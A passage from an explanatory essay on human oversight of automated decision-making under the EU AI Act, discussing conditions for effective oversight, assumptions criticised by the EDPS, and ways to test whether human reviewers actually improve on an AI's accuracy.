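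Many existing systems may also fall outside the oversight rules. The rules cover a system already on the market when they start to apply only if its design later changes significantly, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. One reason for the delay was a lack of technical standards. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, lists only one published standard for high-risk systems, on quality management.

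### Four conditions, and how each fails

Sterz and colleagues offer a general definition that could fill the gap. They assume that the main purpose of oversight is to reduce risk. An overseer can do this only if she is able to take an action that would prevent the harm (power to intervene), knows about the danger and what to do (understanding), can choose that action and carry it out (self-control), and wants to do so (fitting intentions). They argue that anyone with power, understanding and self-control is morally responsible for the outcome, so effective oversight is moral responsibility plus fitting intentions. By this definition, an operator who had no real chance to prevent an accident was neither an effective overseer nor morally responsible for it, which supports Elish's complaint about "moral crumple zones".

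Overseers often lack power because their managers withhold it. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), a paper from the European Data Protection Supervisor, the privacy regulator for EU institutions, describes Polish job centres that used an algorithm between 2014 and 2019 to decide how much help each unemployed person got. Advisers could officially override it, but some local managers discouraged or banned this because they feared scrutiny from above. In the experiment in *Don't blame me* (2026), people who oversaw a drone without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable and less connected to its crash than people who had such a choice. Overseers without power may therefore also feel less responsible.

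Staff don't properly understand a score when they have no training in how to read it. Judges and police officers in the Basque Country reportedly had this problem with a tool that predicts severe violence by a partner, and some followed it uncritically. Training may not be enough because, as Barot notes, judging whether a score is right would usually mean repeating the analysis that produced it.

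Self-control depends heavily on the job. Sterz and colleagues give the example of overseeing a fleet of self-driving cars, which could be so dull that any normal person's mind would wander. Heavy workloads can have a similar effect. Social media moderators may have only seconds to judge each violent or abusive post, often without counselling. The EDPS calls this condition "agency" and defines it as being able to override the system when appropriate. This definition makes agency hard to distinguish from power, and an exhausted moderator with full authority would seem to meet it.

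Targets can undermine the intentions of the people overseeing a system. Between 2016 and 2019, Australia's Robodebt scheme compared welfare recipients' reported income with tax records and sent out debt notices when the figures differed. Employees were supposed to review the notices, but many approved them without a proper check because management rewarded volume over accuracy. The EDPS also describes a study by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre of 1,400 professionals in hiring and lending. They were no more likely to follow an AI designed to be fair than one that wasn't, and they tended to put the company's interests before fairness. Sterz and colleagues find little in the AI Act about intentions, since it regulates actions. This is a serious gap if the employer who must provide the oversight also sets the targets that undermine it.

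Measures meant to improve oversight can distort it. If a loan officer has to write a report whenever she overrides the AI, but not when she accepts its output, she may accept outputs she doubts. Asking for a short reason in both cases would remove this incentive.

The four conditions are useful for finding out why oversight failed, but not for proving that it works. Whenever a radiologist misses an error, one can say afterwards that she didn't understand the case well enough. Sterz and colleagues also leave open how much power or understanding is enough, because this depends on the setting.

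### Mistaken assumptions about oversight

The EDPS paper describes 12 assumptions as mistaken or too optimistic. One is that a system will hand over to a person when it meets an unusual case, although it may have no way to recognise one. Another is that oversight can make up for a defective system. The paper also warns against assuming that a decision isn't automated just because a person supervises it. It advises organisations to treat a system as if it were making the decisions itself when staff rely heavily on its recommendations.

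It also rejects the assumption that people and machines work better together. Its example is the Boeing 737 MAX, whose software repeatedly pushed the nose down while poorly informed pilots struggled to override it. This combination clearly failed, but two crashes can't show how people and machines usually perform together. Vaccaro and colleagues' meta-analyses are much better evidence, and they support the EDPS on average, though not for every task.

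The paper calls the belief that explanations improve oversight a sometimes misleading assumption, yet it recommends that AI systems explain their decisions. These positions are compatible if explanations help only under some conditions, and the paper cites Vasconcelos and colleagues' finding that they are most useful when the task is hard and the explanation simple. But the paper's own counterexample to the assumption involves simple explanations. In a 2021 study of 220 clinicians choosing antidepressants, wrong recommendations with limited but easily understood explanations made the clinicians less accurate, which suggests that an explanation can be easy to understand without making the recommendation easy to check.

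Barot's review for the CNIL discusses the same study. Clinicians did about equally well with and without the AI's recommendations, and worse than the AI alone in both cases. When the AI was wrong, clinicians who saw its advice did worse than those who didn't. Clinicians more familiar with such systems followed both correct and incorrect recommendations less often, so familiarity made them more sceptical without helping them tell good advice from bad.

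The review compares five ways to involve a person and an AI in a decision. The AI can advise the person before they decide, raise an alert for them to check, or offer a second opinion after they have formed a view. An algorithm can also choose which cases go to the person, or the person and the AI can judge separately and let a third party settle disagreements. Barot favours the second opinion and the separate judgements because both let the person think independently. She warns that people may then cling to their first answer, and experiments on judging first have had mixed results.

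Letting an algorithm choose which cases a person judges, as deferral does, avoids these biases, but Barot thinks it needs further human involvement to meet the GDPR and the AI Act. The hybrid confirmation tree, which resembles her separate judgements, has a legal advantage over deferral because a person judges every case.

### Testing whether oversight works

Organisations often know what share of a system's recommendations their staff follow, but they can learn little from this rate alone about whether human review improves accuracy. An audit of VioGén, which assesses the risk of domestic violence in Spain, found that police officers followed its recommendations 95% of the time. Suppose an AI is right in 950 of 1,000 yes-or-no cases and reviewers override 50, so the agreement rate is also 95%. If those 50 are exactly the AI's errors, every final decision is right. If reviewers pick the 50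 at random, they correct two or three errors and change 47 or 48 right answers to wrong ones, so accuracy falls to about 90.5%.

A useful test therefore reports two override rates, one for the AI's wrong outputs (r in the override formula) and one for its right outputs (f). Measuring them requires cases with known answers, which are often unavailable in real work.

Planting errors is one way to get such cases. Airport security staff already use Threat Image Projection, software that inserts fictional threats into X-ray images of luggage and immediately tells the screener whether she spotted them. A lender could similarly give its loan officers invented applications in which the AI has misread a payment record. The lender would have to include correct recommendations too, since an officer who rejected everything would catch every planted error.

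The lender would also need to plant many errors. If an officer catches 10 of 20, her true catch rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 27% to 73%. If she catches 50 of 100, the range narrows to about 40–60%. But planting many errors makes them more common than usual, and people find common things more easily than rare ones, so the test may overstate how many real errors she catches. Planted errors also work best for mistakes of fact, because nobody can plant a wrong prediction about a real applicant without knowing whether that applicant will repay.

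To find out what the reviewer adds, an organisation has to compare how the AI alone, the reviewer alone and the two together perform on similar cases. It can do this by recording the AI's output in every case before review and hiding that output from the reviewer in a random sample. Green would require agencies to test the combination before adopting a system, but organisations should repeat the tests after adoption because the AI, the cases and the reviewers' skills all change.

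### Beating the AI or matching the unaided person

These comparisons suggest two standards for success. The person and the AI together must be more accurate than the AI alone and at least as accurate as the person alone.

A reviewer whose only purpose is accuracy, such as a radiologist who reads mammograms the software classifies as normal with high confidence, should be kept only if she is more accurate than the AI. Otherwise, her work costs money and may harm patients. But this standard gets harder to meet as the AI improves, and it doesn't account for other reasons to have a human reviewer, such as explaining a decision to an applicant or hearing an appeal.

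The right standard for deciding whether to introduce an AI is that people are at least as accurate with it as without it. A hospital shouldn't adopt a system that makes its doctors less accurate, however well the system performs alone. But this standard is far too easy as a test of oversight when the AI is better than the person, because the person can meet it by approving everything.

AI advice can raise doctors' average accuracy and still leave patients worse off. Suppose the AI is right in 90% of cases, and its advice makes doctors 10 percentage points more accurate in those cases but 30 points less accurate in the rest. Their overall accuracy rises by 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 30 = 6 points. But if the mistakes the AI causes are more than three times as harmful as those it prevents, the advice does more harm than good. A hospital should report results separately for cases where the AI was right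 and wrong, and weigh the errors by the harm they cause.

Neither standard is the legal one. The ICO's criteria concern what the reviewer knows, does and has authority to change, so she could meet all of them and still make decisions less accurate. If the law requires a human reviewer and she can't improve on the AI's accuracy, the organisation can't remove her, but it can change her job. For example, it could have her judge the case separately, or ask her to override the AI only when she can name a fact it lacks or has wrong.
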